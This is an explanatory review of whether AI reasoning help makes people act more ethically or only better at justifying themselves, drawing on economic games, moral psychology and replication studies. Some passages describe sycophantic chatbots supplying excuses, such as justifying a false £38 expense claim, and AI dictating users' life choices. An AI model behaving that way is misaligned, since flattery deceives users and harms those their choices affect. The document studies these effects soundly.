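# Whether AI Help with Reasoning Makes People Act More Ethically or Justify Themselves Better

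## The question and the terms it needs

Reasoning assistance is help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system with thinking a decision through. People have long taken moral questions and quarrels to friends, priests and advice columnists, and they now also take them to chatbots, which can produce facts, arguments or a judgement within seconds. Psychology, economics and philosophy all bear on the open question of whether this help leads people to behave better or mostly equips them to defend what they were going to do anyway. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, estimated in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that people wanted guidance about their own lives in roughly 6% of conversations.

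A hypothetical employee returns from a work trip and claims £38 for a taxi fare she never paid. A week later it bothers her, and she asks a chatbot whether it was fair, mentioning that she worked two unpaid evenings on the trip. In one version of the conversation, the chatbot treats the overtime and the taxi as separate matters. It points out that an expense claim is a statement about what she spent, and asks whether she would be comfortable telling her manager what the £38 was for. She would not, so she pays it back and perhaps asks about the overtime. In another version, the chatbot calculates that the unpaid evenings were worth well over £38 and adds that firms often rely on this sort of goodwill. Every statement in this reply may be true, but she keeps the money and now has a justification she lacked before.

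A reason that favours her may still be a good one. If the firm really does let staff recover overtime through expenses, a good adviser should tell her to stop worrying. Her account is a *rationalization* because she favoured keeping the money on other grounds and then found reasons that made keeping it look justified. An *excuse*, as experimenters use the word, is a reason that lets a person act selfishly while still looking good to themselves or others.

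On the *improvement hypothesis*, reasoning assistance makes people act more ethically because it brings up consequences and other people's interests that they had overlooked. More people should then repay and fewer should lie, even where the better act requires a sacrifice. On the *excuse hypothesis*, people take from the assistance whatever supports the option they already wanted. Their conduct then doesn't improve, and it gets worse mainly where the assistance supplies a respectable reason for selfishness. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the case warrants, would make such reasons easy to find.

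Both hypotheses predict that people will come away more articulate, and probably more confident. An employee can give reasons for repaying the money or for keeping it, so the test has to be what people do. People can find advice more convincing without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after chatting with an AI, chatting with another person, or receiving no advice. They found the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advice, yet donations did not differ significantly among the three groups. Chat records alone can't show whether behavior changed either, and Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not reveal how people acted afterwards.

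Assistance may also change nothing. If the employee would have kept the £38 anyway and feels no better about it after the chat, she has not gained an excuse. An unchanged choice supports the excuse hypothesis only if something else changed, such as how guilty she feels or how well she can defend herself. Both hypotheses could be right, about different people or different kinds of help.

### Four forms of assistance

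A chatbot can help the employee in four ways. It can prompt her to think longer, by suggesting that she sleep on it. It can give her facts about consequences, such as the firm's rules and whose budget the £38 comes out of. It can offer arguments for or against keeping the money. Or it can give a verdict that she should pay it back.

Research on human *deliberation*, meaning slow, effortful thinking rather than quick intuition, applies mainly to AI help that prompts people to think longer. In a typical experiment, some participants must choose within ten seconds and others must wait at least that long. Those who wait get no new facts or arguments. If waiting made them stingier, that would be a reason to worry about chatbots that tell users to take their time, but weak evidence about a chatbot that explains what a donation to a malaria charity pays for.

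Real conversations mix these forms of help. In the chats that Maier and colleagues collected, the AI shared facts about the charity, stated a preference and gave reasons for its recommendations, all more often than human advisers did. It suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the humans. An experiment on "AI advice" therefore tests several forms of help at once, and it could find no overall effect even if the facts raised donations and the arguments lowered them.

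Someone who waits ten seconds does her own thinking in that time, whereas a chatbot can do it for her. Some users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described working through ethical dilemmas with an AI much as one would discuss values and responsibilities with another person, a use that extends a person's own thinking. Others questioned whether AI should have any part in shaping moral beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, documents something closer to AI replacing the user's thinking. In one pattern, over conversations that ran from about ten exchanges to more than 200, the AI ruled on users' spending, dating and careers. Users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing, and frequently adopted its standards "without independent moral reasoning". A person in that position might well behave better if the AI's verdicts are good, but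 this can't be predicted from studies of deliberation, because she has hardly deliberated.

### Three games

Much of the evidence on ethical conduct comes from small games in which participants make *incentivised choices*, which determine real payments to themselves or others.

In the **dictator game**, one participant receives some money, say £10, and decides how much to give to another person, who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing. In a meta-analysis that *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* summarises, the average gift was 28% of the money, and about 64% of players gave something. The recipient can also be a charity, as in the £97 lottery.

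In one version of the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players choose at the same time whether to pay 40 cents to give the other 80. If both pay, each ends up 40 cents ahead. If neither pays, nothing changes. If only one pays, that player loses 40 cents and the other gains 80. Each player is 40 cents better off not paying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both pay than if neither does.

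*Human Cooperation* (2013) defines the **public goods game** as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Four people each receive 40 cents and decide, without consulting, how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If player *i* contributes *c*ᵢ cents, the payoff is

payoff of *i* = 40 − *c*ᵢ + (2 ÷ 4) × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄).

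Each cent that a player contributes comes back to that player as half a cent, a loss of half a cent. The group as a whole gets two cents back for it. For players who contribute either everything or nothing, the payoffs in cents are:

| Other players who contribute everything | You contribute 40 | You keep 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 |

Keeping the money pays 20 cents more in every row, but if all four people keep it, they finish with 40 cents each instead of the 80 they would have had if everyone had contributed. In a single anonymous round, nobody can earn a reputation or punish a free-rider, so a contribution looks like cooperation for its own sake.

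### What the measures miss

Researchers have no agreed scale for how ethical a person is, so they use proxies, each of which is incomplete. These include honesty and *prosocial behaviour*, meaning actions that benefit others but require some personal sacrifice, such as giving, cooperating and making amends.

How much people give in a game predicts rather poorly how much they give elsewhere, unless the game resembles the other situation. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) cites an earlier review in which the average correlation between games and behaviour outside the laboratory was 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the paper's own experiments, participants played a version of the dictator game. Days later, as they left another session with €15 in notes and coins, they met a charity collector in a university square.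 Giving in the standard game had a correlation of 0.21 with what they gave her. The correlation rose to 0.65 in a version where players had earned the money, the recipient was a charity and the request was made face to face. Earning the money accounted for most of the rise. Even so, donations in the square had almost no relation (0.02) to the interest the same people later showed in volunteering. A finding that AI advice leaves donations from a windfall unchanged, like that of Maier and colleagues, is therefore only tentative evidence about generosity beyond windfalls.

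The motive behind a gift is also uncertain. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, argue that people mainly pursue self-interest as long as they can appear fair to others and even to themselves. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* found that when real money was at stake, sharing was associated with politeness (respect for other people and for norms) but not with compassion. A chatbot that made people less anxious about looking fair could reduce their giving in such a game without making them less kind.

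Cooperation is hard to interpret because some players do not understand the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) responded to researchers who had put misunderstanding at only 2.5% to 4%. In one of those researchers' own experiments, they pointed out, 74% of players had passed a quiz on the rules but answered incorrectly when asked whether the contribution that earns a player most depends on what the others contribute. (It does not, as the table shows.) In a separate experiment with 2,042 participants, about 40% failed a comprehension question. If a chatbot explains the rules and contributions fall, the assistance may therefore have made people more selfish, or it may only have cleared up a mistake. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when firms fix prices.

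Honesty experiments often pay people according to a report that nobody checks, such as the number they rolled on a die. If a group reports too many sixes to be chance, some people lied, but any one six could be genuine. The evidence is mixed on whether these tests predict dishonesty in daily life. *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (2016) found that public transport passengers' dishonesty in laboratory tasks correlated with fare-dodging, but other researchers have found no link between dishonesty in the lab and in daily life. The tests also leave out most of what makes lying serious, because misreporting a die roll doesn't hurt a friend or customer.

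Apology is the proxy closest to the quarrels people bring to chatbots, and the easiest to fake. Asking participants how willing they are to apologise or repair a relationship measures an intention. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, found a correlation of only 0.27 between how helpful people said they were and how much they shared in the dictator game. The correlation may be low partly because people's acts differ from their intentions, and partly because the game measures sharing inconsistently. The paper cites studies in which people's choices correlated at roughly 0.6 with their own choices six weeks earlier and at 0.36 after about four months. An apology is also not always the ethical outcome, since sometimes the other person owes it.

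### Statistical terms

An *effect size* expresses a difference in a form that can be compared across studies. It is usually the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, the AI's advice was rated 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than human advice. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical rating of the AI's advice was higher than about 82% of the ratings of human advice. Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice and £30.40 with no advice. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about £24, so the effect size is about 0.19. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in groups of about 140 people.

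*Preregistration* means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. This stops them from trying ten comparisons and reporting only the one that worked. Maier and colleagues preregistered their experiment and identify which of their later analyses were not part of the plan.

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The 28% average for the dictator game comes from a meta-analysis of 131 papers. Pooling does not correct flaws in the studies themselves, and if researchers don't publish the studies that found no effect, the pooled effect will be too large.

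Experimenters assign participants to conditions at random so that the groups start out alike. *Analysis of everyone assigned* to a condition keeps them alike by counting all participants, including those who ignored the instructions. Horowitz and Michalaki, in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, describe a case where the choice of whom to count changed the result. Twenty-one research teams repeated an experiment in which people had to decide on a contribution to a public goods game either within ten seconds or after a delay of at least ten seconds. When everyone was counted, the hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less than the delayed group, a negligible difference. When only those who obeyed the time limits were counted, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more. Selection probably explains this, because slow deciders tend to contribute less, and removing them from the hurried group leaves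 more generous people. An experiment on AI advice can go wrong in the same way if its analysts drop everyone who closed the chat early, because those may be the people who disliked what they read.

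## Theories of what reasoning does to conduct

The improvement hypothesis reflects an old picture of morality, in which people have selfish impulses and reason keeps them under control. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* calls this the "deliberate-morality view". The excuse hypothesis is closer to the view of David Hume, who thought reason was "the slave of the passions". Philosophers, psychologists and economists have since developed both pictures into more definite theories. They were all writing about people rather than chatbots, so the predictions about AI here are inferences from their work.

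### Reasons that widen concern

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas and studied how they argued. In the best known, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg found six levels of increasing sophistication in the answers. According to the summary of his theory in Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), children start as egoists who judge acts by what happens to themselves, and move up the levels as they learn to see a situation from other people's perspectives. Kohlberg accepted that emotion influences moral decisions, but he thought people made them by reasoning. But he scored people's reasons rather than their choices, so his interviews don't show how people would act.

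In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gave a reason why moral talk might constrain conduct. People who live in groups have to justify themselves to one another, and "it's good for me" persuades nobody else. A justification has to appeal to something that others could accept from their own position. The employee who claimed £38 for an imaginary taxi can't defend the claim by saying that she wanted the money. She has to say something like "people who work unpaid evenings may make it up through expenses", which also allows her colleagues to do the same, even when she loses by it. Singer extended the argument to groups. If my interests don't count for more just because they are mine, it is hard to see why my group's interests should count for more than those of outsiders. He compared reasoning to an escalator because it can carry people further than they meant to go.

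But people can talk impartially and act selfishly. In Hume's version of this objection, we can learn through reason that an action will kill many innocent people, but this gives us no motive to avoid it unless we already care about them. Singer answers that people are uncomfortable with inconsistency, so once they have defended a principle, they feel some pressure to live by it. This is only partly convincing, because the employee can also remove the inconsistency by finding an exception for her own case. Whether she gets away with it depends largely on whether anyone challenges her.

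If Kohlberg and Singer are right, being able to get arguments with almost no effort should widen people's concern, especially for those they had overlooked. The effect should be larger when a chatbot asks users to justify themselves than when it writes the justification for them, because users who give no reasons of their own have not committed themselves to anything.

### Judgement first, reasons afterwards

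Haidt opens his paper with a story about a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, though the story rules it out. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Haidt argues that a quick intuition produced the judgement, and that people then defended it like a lawyer rather than weighing the matter like a judge.

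Jonathan Haidt's *social intuitionist model* has six links. An intuition causes a judgement, and the person then looks for reasons to support it. Those reasons can sway other people, who can also be swayed simply because their friends have made a judgement. Less often, a person reasons her way to a judgement that overrides her intuition, or comes to feel differently after privately considering another point of view.

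Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and concluded that factual beliefs shape moral judgements. Haidt points out that a gut feeling against abortion could equally have produced the belief. In a study he ran with two colleagues, Americans and Brazilians judged acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog. How much witnessing an act would bother them predicted their judgements better than whether they thought it did harm. Haidt also argues that moral action correlates more with moral emotion than with moral reasoning. This claim matters most for AI assistance, because it implies that people could become better at reasoning without behaving any better.

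Stories about incest and dead pets favour Haidt's theory because they leave so little to reason about. An expense claim gives people more to consider, including rules and a budget that somebody else has to manage. In 2003, David Pizarro and Paul Bloom made the broader objection that reasoning can train later intuitions. Someone who gives up meat because of an argument may eventually find meat disgusting, and her quick reaction then comes from earlier reasoning. Haidt replied that this happens, but seldom without prompting from other people. He had originally claimed only that moral reasoning is "rarely the direct cause" of moral judgement, and he accepted that following intuition can have disastrous results in public policy.

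On Haidt's account, a chatbot that helps the employee defend herself speeds up her self-justification without changing her conduct. A chatbot that mentions the colleague whose budget paid for the taxi acts more like another person in the conversation, and may give her a new intuition. The number of arguments available would then matter less than who raises them and whether they make her feel anything.

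### Why biased reasoning might be useful

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber agree that people reason like lawyers, and proposed an explanation in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). According to their *argumentative theory*, reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and check what others told them. People produce biased and rather lazy arguments because a speaker gains by finding points for her own side and can leave the objections to her listener. They judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own, since a listener can lose both by believing falsehoods and by rejecting good information.

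Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested whether people judge other people's arguments more critically than their own in *The selective laziness of reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong.

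Nobody has much of a stake in a logic problem, though. Ziva Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that people may be far less demanding about an argument that lets them keep £38. Mercier and Sperber largely accept this, but hold that people examine an argument closely when they dislike its conclusion, so biases tend to cancel out in groups whose members disagree and build up in like-minded ones. A user alone with a chatbot that agrees with her is in a position similar to that of a like-minded group. On this theory, easily obtained arguments improve conduct only if some of them are unwelcome, and a chatbot that lists supporting points on request will mostly make users more confident.

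In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), Fiery Cushman defended rationalization, in which people act first and then work out beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable. Much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which can contain useful information that a person has never put into words. When she invents a reason for what she did, she turns some of that information into beliefs she can use elsewhere, even if the reason played no part in causing the act. Suppose someone never sends emails while angry, purely out of habit. When a friend asks why, she says she likes to check her facts first. That wasn't the reason, but she may now start checking her facts before she complains in meetings.

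People can learn the wrong lesson from greed in the same way. If the employee pockets the £38 on impulse and then decides that firms owe their staff for overtime, that belief will justify her next claim too. Cushman argues that rationalization is useful on average because people's habits and instincts are mostly well adapted. But a habit can be well adapted for the person who has it and still be bad for everyone else. His theory suggests that if chatbots supplied reasons for everything people did, conduct would become more consistent, with both considerate habits and dishonest ones, such as fiddling expenses, spreading to new situations.

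### Bear and Rand's model of intuition and deliberation

Adam Bear and David Rand asked in 2016 which mixture of intuition and deliberation would evolve among agents who only do what benefits them. Their model formalises the social heuristics hypothesis, the claim that intuition favours what usually benefits people in daily life, often cooperation, while deliberation favours what benefits them in the case at hand. Bear, Kagan and Rand restated and extended the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (2017).

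Two agents meet, and each can give up *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. With probability 1 − *p* they will never meet again, and the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With probability *p* they will meet repeatedly, so an agent who exploits a partner loses the partner's future cooperation. In these repeated games, both do best if both cooperate. For simplicity, both get nothing if only one cooperates.

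An agent relying on intuition can't distinguish one-off games from repeated ones, so her intuitive response is the same in both. An agent who deliberates identifies the game correctly, but this takes time and attention. The amount needed varies at random from one meeting to the next, with every value between 0 and a maximum *d* equally likely. An agent deliberates if the amount is no higher than her threshold, *T*.

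Only two strategies are stable. *Intuitive defectors* never cooperate and never deliberate. *Dual-process cooperators* cooperate by intuition but switch to defection if they deliberate and discover that the game is one-off. Deliberation saves a dual-process cooperator *c* if the game is one-off and nothing if it is repeated. On average it is therefore worth

*T* = *c*(1 − *p*),

and Bear and colleagues give this same threshold. She deliberates with probability *T* ÷ *d*, or always if *T* is larger than *d*. Dual-process cooperation is stable when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *b*. For evolution to favour it over defection, *p* has to be a little higher, about 0.3 when *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1.

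If *p* = 0.6 and the other values stay the same, the threshold is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so agents deliberate 40% of the time. They cooperate in every repeated game and in the 60% of one-off games where they don't deliberate. If deliberation costs then halve, to a range of 0 to 0.5, and strategies stay fixed, the threshold is still 0.4, but 80% of the possible costs fall below it. Cooperation in one-off games therefore drops from 60% to 20%.

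| Maximum cost of deliberating | How often agents deliberate | Cooperation in one-off games | Average payoff per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 1.70 |

The payoffs are for a population of only dual-process cooperators, after subtracting what they lose by deliberating. When deliberation takes less effort, all of them end up with lower payoffs, because they defect more often and each defection saves the agent 1 but deprives her partner of 4. An Evonomics article about this research argues that institutions that reward cooperation in everyday life create a habit of cooperating that carries over into situations where it isn't rewarded. If deliberation took almost no effort, the habit wouldn't carry over.

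Deliberation in this model only means working out whether cooperation benefits the person deciding. A chatbot does this when it works out whether anyone will ever check the taxi receipt, but not when it explains what repaying the money would do for other people, so the model gives no reason to worry about the second kind of help.

Bear and colleagues also consider deliberation that goes wrong, either through confusion or because it merely helps people rationalize what they already wanted. If deliberation misidentifies the game 10% of the time, agents who deliberate risk defecting in a repeated game and losing the 3 that mutual cooperation would have earned them. With the numbers above, the best threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.18, and cooperation in one-off games rises to about 84%. An adviser known to make mistakes would therefore damage cooperation less than a reliable one.

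Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that the original model leaves no room for altruists, who would cooperate in a one-off game even after thinking about it. In the model, they would earn less than agents who defect, and altruism would die out. Because many people do seem to be altruists, Myrseth and Wollbrant conclude that the model can't settle whether human cooperation is intuitive. Bear and Rand reply that their model is consistent with altruism and helps to explain how it evolved. Cooperation may have evolved because it usually benefited the cooperator, even though people who cooperate do so because they care about others. This reply accounts for someone who helps a stranger without thinking, but not for the people the improvement hypothesis depends on, who think, realise that helping will never benefit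 them, and help anyway.

The result also depends on how the effort needed to deliberate varies. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that when this effort is distributed differently, evolution can also favour agents who defect intuitively and deliberate to cooperate. Making deliberation easier would make those agents more cooperative. The switch from intuitive defection to dual-process cooperation seems fairly robust, since *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) also found it among agents who learned from experience. Those agents deliberated more often, however.

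*Rethinking spontaneous giving* offers a speculative way to combine the social heuristics hypothesis with Kohlberg's view. People's automatic response to an unfamiliar situation may be selfish, and they may need a little thought to notice that it resembles a familiar one where cooperation is normal. Cooperation would then be highest with moderate deliberation, and a chatbot could make people more cooperative if they hadn't thought at all but more selfish if they had already thought a little.

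### Bénabou, Falk and Tirole's model of moral arguments

Bear and Rand's agents never hear an argument. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2020), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Persuasion*, model people who do, and who care to varying degrees about others and about how they look. A person chooses whether to act well (*a* = 1) or not (*a* = 0), and tries to maximise

*U* = (*ve* − *c*)*a* + *μv̂*(*a*).

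Here *e* is the benefit to others she expects from acting well, on a scale from 0 to 1, *v* is how much she cares about that benefit, and *c* is what she gives up by acting well. *v̂*(*a*) is how caring her choice makes her appear, and *μ* is how much that appearance matters to her. Her audience may be other people or her later self, who remembers what she did but not exactly what she felt.

More moral people have a high value of *v*, written *v*ₕ, and the rest have a low value, *v*ₗ, and never act well. The average is *v̄*. More moral people act well if and only if *e* > *e*\*, where

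*v*ₕ*e*\* − *c* + *μ*(*v*ₕ − *v̄*) = 0.

Let *v*ₕ = 2 and *v*ₗ = 0, with equal numbers of each type, so that *v̄* = 1. If *c* = 1 and *μ* = 0.2, then *e*\* = (1 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.4. Suppose the employee is one of the more moral people and initially puts *e* at 0.5. This is above *e*\*, so she repays the £38. If a chatbot tells her that firms budget for such things and she lowers *e* to 0.25, she keeps the money. If she had started at 0.25, hearing about the colleague whose budget paid for the taxi might have raised *e* to 0.6, and she would have repaid it. The arguments don't have to be true to change her decision, as long as she finds a "grain of truth" in them.

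An excuse also protects her image. Where people expect good behaviour, someone who acts selfishly without giving a reason looks like the less moral type, and her image is 0. If she gives the excuse, nobody can tell her from a more moral person who had the same excuse, so her image is the average, 1. The excuse is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to her in reputation alone. Others who hear it from her can then use it too.

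Bénabou and colleagues describe good arguments as scarce. In their model, each person has a probability *x* of coming across an argument unaided and may also hear it from someone else. Chatbots could push *x* towards 1, and the effect would depend on how people behave by default. Suppose the argument is equally likely to be an excuse or a reason to act well, half of people are the more moral type, and people are as likely to hear from someone who could use an excuse as from someone who has no use for one. If *x* is 0.2, more moral people act well 83% of the time where good behaviour is the default and 25% of the time where selfishness is. If *x* rises to 1, everybody knows the argument and the default no longer matters, so the figure falls to 50% in the first case and rises to 50% in the second.

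This calculation assumes that only one argument circulates at a time, but a chatbot can produce arguments for either side on request. It also matters who passes arguments on, because in the model, people with nothing to excuse block excuses and spread reasons to act well. A chatbot has no expense claim to defend, so it could do the same, but a sycophantic one would behave more like a colleague who falsifies his own expenses.

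An adviser can also give a verdict, telling people what to do without giving reasons. Bénabou and colleagues call this an *imperative*, and people follow it only if they trust the adviser. Suppose the employee's cost rises to 1.4, so that *e*\* becomes 0.6, and every value of *e* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her. If an adviser tells her the facts, she acts well whenever *e* is above 0.6, which is 40% of the time. If the adviser instead says "do it" whenever *e* is above 0.3, she acts well 70% of the time, because she knows that *e* averages 0.65 in those cases, which is above *e*\*. But if the adviser says "do it" whenever *e* is above 0.1, the average is only 0.55, and she ignores the advice. A chatbot with good judgement might therefore change conduct more through verdicts than through facts, but it would lose this influence if it moralised about everything.

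### When anyone can get an excuse

An excuse persuades other people partly because not everyone has one. Suppose a manager thinks 20% of employees with doubtful claims have a good reason and can always explain it, and that one in ten of the other 80% can invent something equally convincing. When she hears a convincing reason, the chance that it is genuine is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08), or about 71%. If chatbots enable all the others to invent one, the chance drops to 20%, the same as before she heard the reason. This also hurts employees with honest reasons, because a convincing explanation no longer sets them apart. The manager would have to ask for something harder to fake, such as a record of the hours they worked.

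Bénabou and colleagues come close to this point in an extension where people search for their own reasons. Having an excuse then suggests that a person may have looked for one. A group develops a standard for how strong an excuse has to be, and giving one that falls short is worse than giving none. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2018) noted in an earlier version of the paper, *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, that people may think of a rationale themselves or get it from someone who has their own purpose. They don't discuss what happens when searching takes no effort, but the standard would probably rise.

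It is less clear that people would become equally strict with themselves. An employee who asks a chatbot to justify her claim knows that she asked, and if she judged herself as her manager does, the answer wouldn't make her feel any better. But she may forget that she asked, or the chatbot may offer the excuse while she is asking about something else. An excuse can also convince her that keeping the money does no harm, and she will then keep it even if the excuse wouldn't persuade anyone else. Excuses would probably stop persuading other people before they stopped persuading the people who use them, so easily obtained excuses should do the most harm in choices that nobody else sees.

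## Experiments on quick and slow decisions to cooperate or give

The idea behind Bear and Rand's model came from experiments that Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012. People who decided quickly in those experiments gave more to a common pot than people who had to wait. Researchers have since tested tens of thousands of people, and most tests found little or no difference.

### The 2012 experiments and the first objections

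Rand, Greene and Nowak ran one version of a four-player public goods game with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and another with students in a laboratory. In both versions, participants had to either decide within ten seconds or wait ten seconds before deciding.

Another experiment used a writing prompt, of a kind researchers call *induction*, instead of controlling how long participants took to decide. Before playing, participants wrote about a time when following their intuition, or reasoning carefully, had turned out well or badly. Those who wrote in favour of intuition or against careful reasoning contributed more.

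In *Registered Replication Report* (2017), Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues reanalysed the student data with every participant included. The hurried students contributed 49.4% of their money on average and the delayed students 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, a range that allows for chance variation, ran from −1.8 to 19 percentage points, so these results alone could not rule out that hurrying made no difference. The original analysis looked more convincing because it left out people who broke the time rules, and about half of the participants had failed to answer in time. With those people excluded, the gap was 15.3 points.

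Gustav Tinghög and colleagues objected to this in 2013. Neither of the timed experiments showed a significant difference when all participants were included, and their own three attempts to repeat the online one found no effect. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that the difference was significant when they combined their two experiments. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester then made eight comparisons in three online experiments for *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014). Hurried players gave more in four comparisons, less in three and the same in one. Overall, they gave very slightly less.

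Rand's team suggested that such failures occur because people who often take part in these studies may learn that cooperating in a one-off game loses them money, so their quick responses no longer reflect daily life. The description of the game might also matter. In an earlier experiment, time pressure had raised cooperation when the researchers presented the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard wording. Cone and Rand tested this again with a large sample in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014), and time pressure again raised cooperation in the competitive version. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can attribute almost any null result to experienced players or the wrong wording.

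### The 21-laboratory replication

Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen planned a much larger test with extensive advice from Rand. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries followed the plan with 3,596 participants, who each received $4 or a similar amount in local currency. Among all participants, the hurried and delayed groups gave almost the same amount. The hurried group gave 10.37 points more only when the analysis was limited to people who obeyed the time limits.

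Only 34.1% of the hurried group answered within the ten-second limit, while 92.5% of the delayed group waited as long as instructed. Excluding everyone who didn't comply therefore removes about two-thirds of the hurried group but few people from the delayed group, which can create a false effect. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 70% whatever their instructions, and the rest decide slowly and contribute 55%. Both groups then average 60%. If an analyst excludes the slow deciders who missed the ten-second limit, the hurried group's average rises to 70%, while the delayed group's stays at about 60% because nearly everyone in it waited long enough. The analyst would then wrongly attribute the 10-point difference to the instructions.

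The results from the Copenhagen laboratory look very much like this:

| Copenhagen participants | Hurried group | Delayed group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 53.5% (107 people) | 61.0% (109 people) |
| Only those who obeyed the time limit | 73.3% (42 people) | 60.0% (100 people) |

The hurried group went from less generous to more generous only because it no longer included 65 people, who had given about 41% on average.

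Counting everyone also has a weakness, because comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of following an instruction if hardly anybody follows it. In Allahabad, only 8 of the 88 hurried participants answered in time, and the group took 41 seconds on average. But the instruction did speed people up in the other 20 laboratories, where the hurried groups averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the delayed groups between 22 and 34.

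The full results also make an effect as large as 10 points unlikely. If hurrying had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34.1% who answered in time and had not affected the rest, the hurried group as a whole would have given about 3.5 points more, which is outside the confidence interval of −2.6 to 1.9. An effect of up to about 5 points on the people who answered in time would still fit the data. As Bouwmeester and colleagues point out, the larger figure is plausible only if time pressure made the people who missed the limit less cooperative, and there is no independent evidence for that.

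The effect also did not appear when the analysis took account of Rand's suggestions about experience and confusion. The hurried group gave 2.19 points less among participants who were new to such games, and 0.64 points less among those who understood the rules.

### Other ways to prevent deliberation

A ten-second limit may be too long to isolate intuition. In the usual design, participants can study the instructions without a time limit, so they may have made up their minds before the clock starts. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* describes an experiment in which the time limit applied to the instruction screen. Under this extreme pressure, players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less. This might mean that people's quickest impulses are selfish, but players who have to read and choose at the same time may also understand the game less well.

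Experimenters can also distract people with a second task, which they call *cognitive load*. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, 206 people played with 20 partners in turn, and about half of them had to classify tones as they played. The distracted players cooperated less. But players could pay after each round to reduce a partner's earnings, and the threat of this punishment can make cooperation profitable. When it does, the social heuristics hypothesis also implies that deliberation should increase cooperation, so the result is stronger evidence against the simple claim that thinking makes people selfish than against the hypothesis.

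*Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) reports the most persuasive timed experiment in favour of the hypothesis. Isler and colleagues redesigned the procedure so that most people would obey the time limits, and they checked whether players understood the game. Time pressure increased cooperation. Misunderstanding didn't explain the increase, and selective exclusion can't easily explain it either. But they also counted 27 earlier studies that had manipulated decision time in this kind of game. Groups unconnected to Rand's had run 12 of them, and none of the 12 had found that time pressure increased cooperation. A year later, the experiment in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) again found no significant effect, with or without the people who had misunderstood the rules. The 2018 result is a reason to keep the question open, but it is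 a single positive result, and many independent experiments have failed to find the effect.

### Two meta-analyses

In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. He separated pure cooperation, which can't benefit the person cooperating, from strategic cooperation, which can, for instance because a partner will respond. Promoting intuition over deliberation led to 17.3% more pure cooperation and made no significant difference to strategic cooperation, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. His tests found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

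The 17.3% is relative to how much people cooperated when they deliberated. The difference was about 6 percentage points as a share of the money they could have contributed, or about 4 when people who had ignored their instructions were included.

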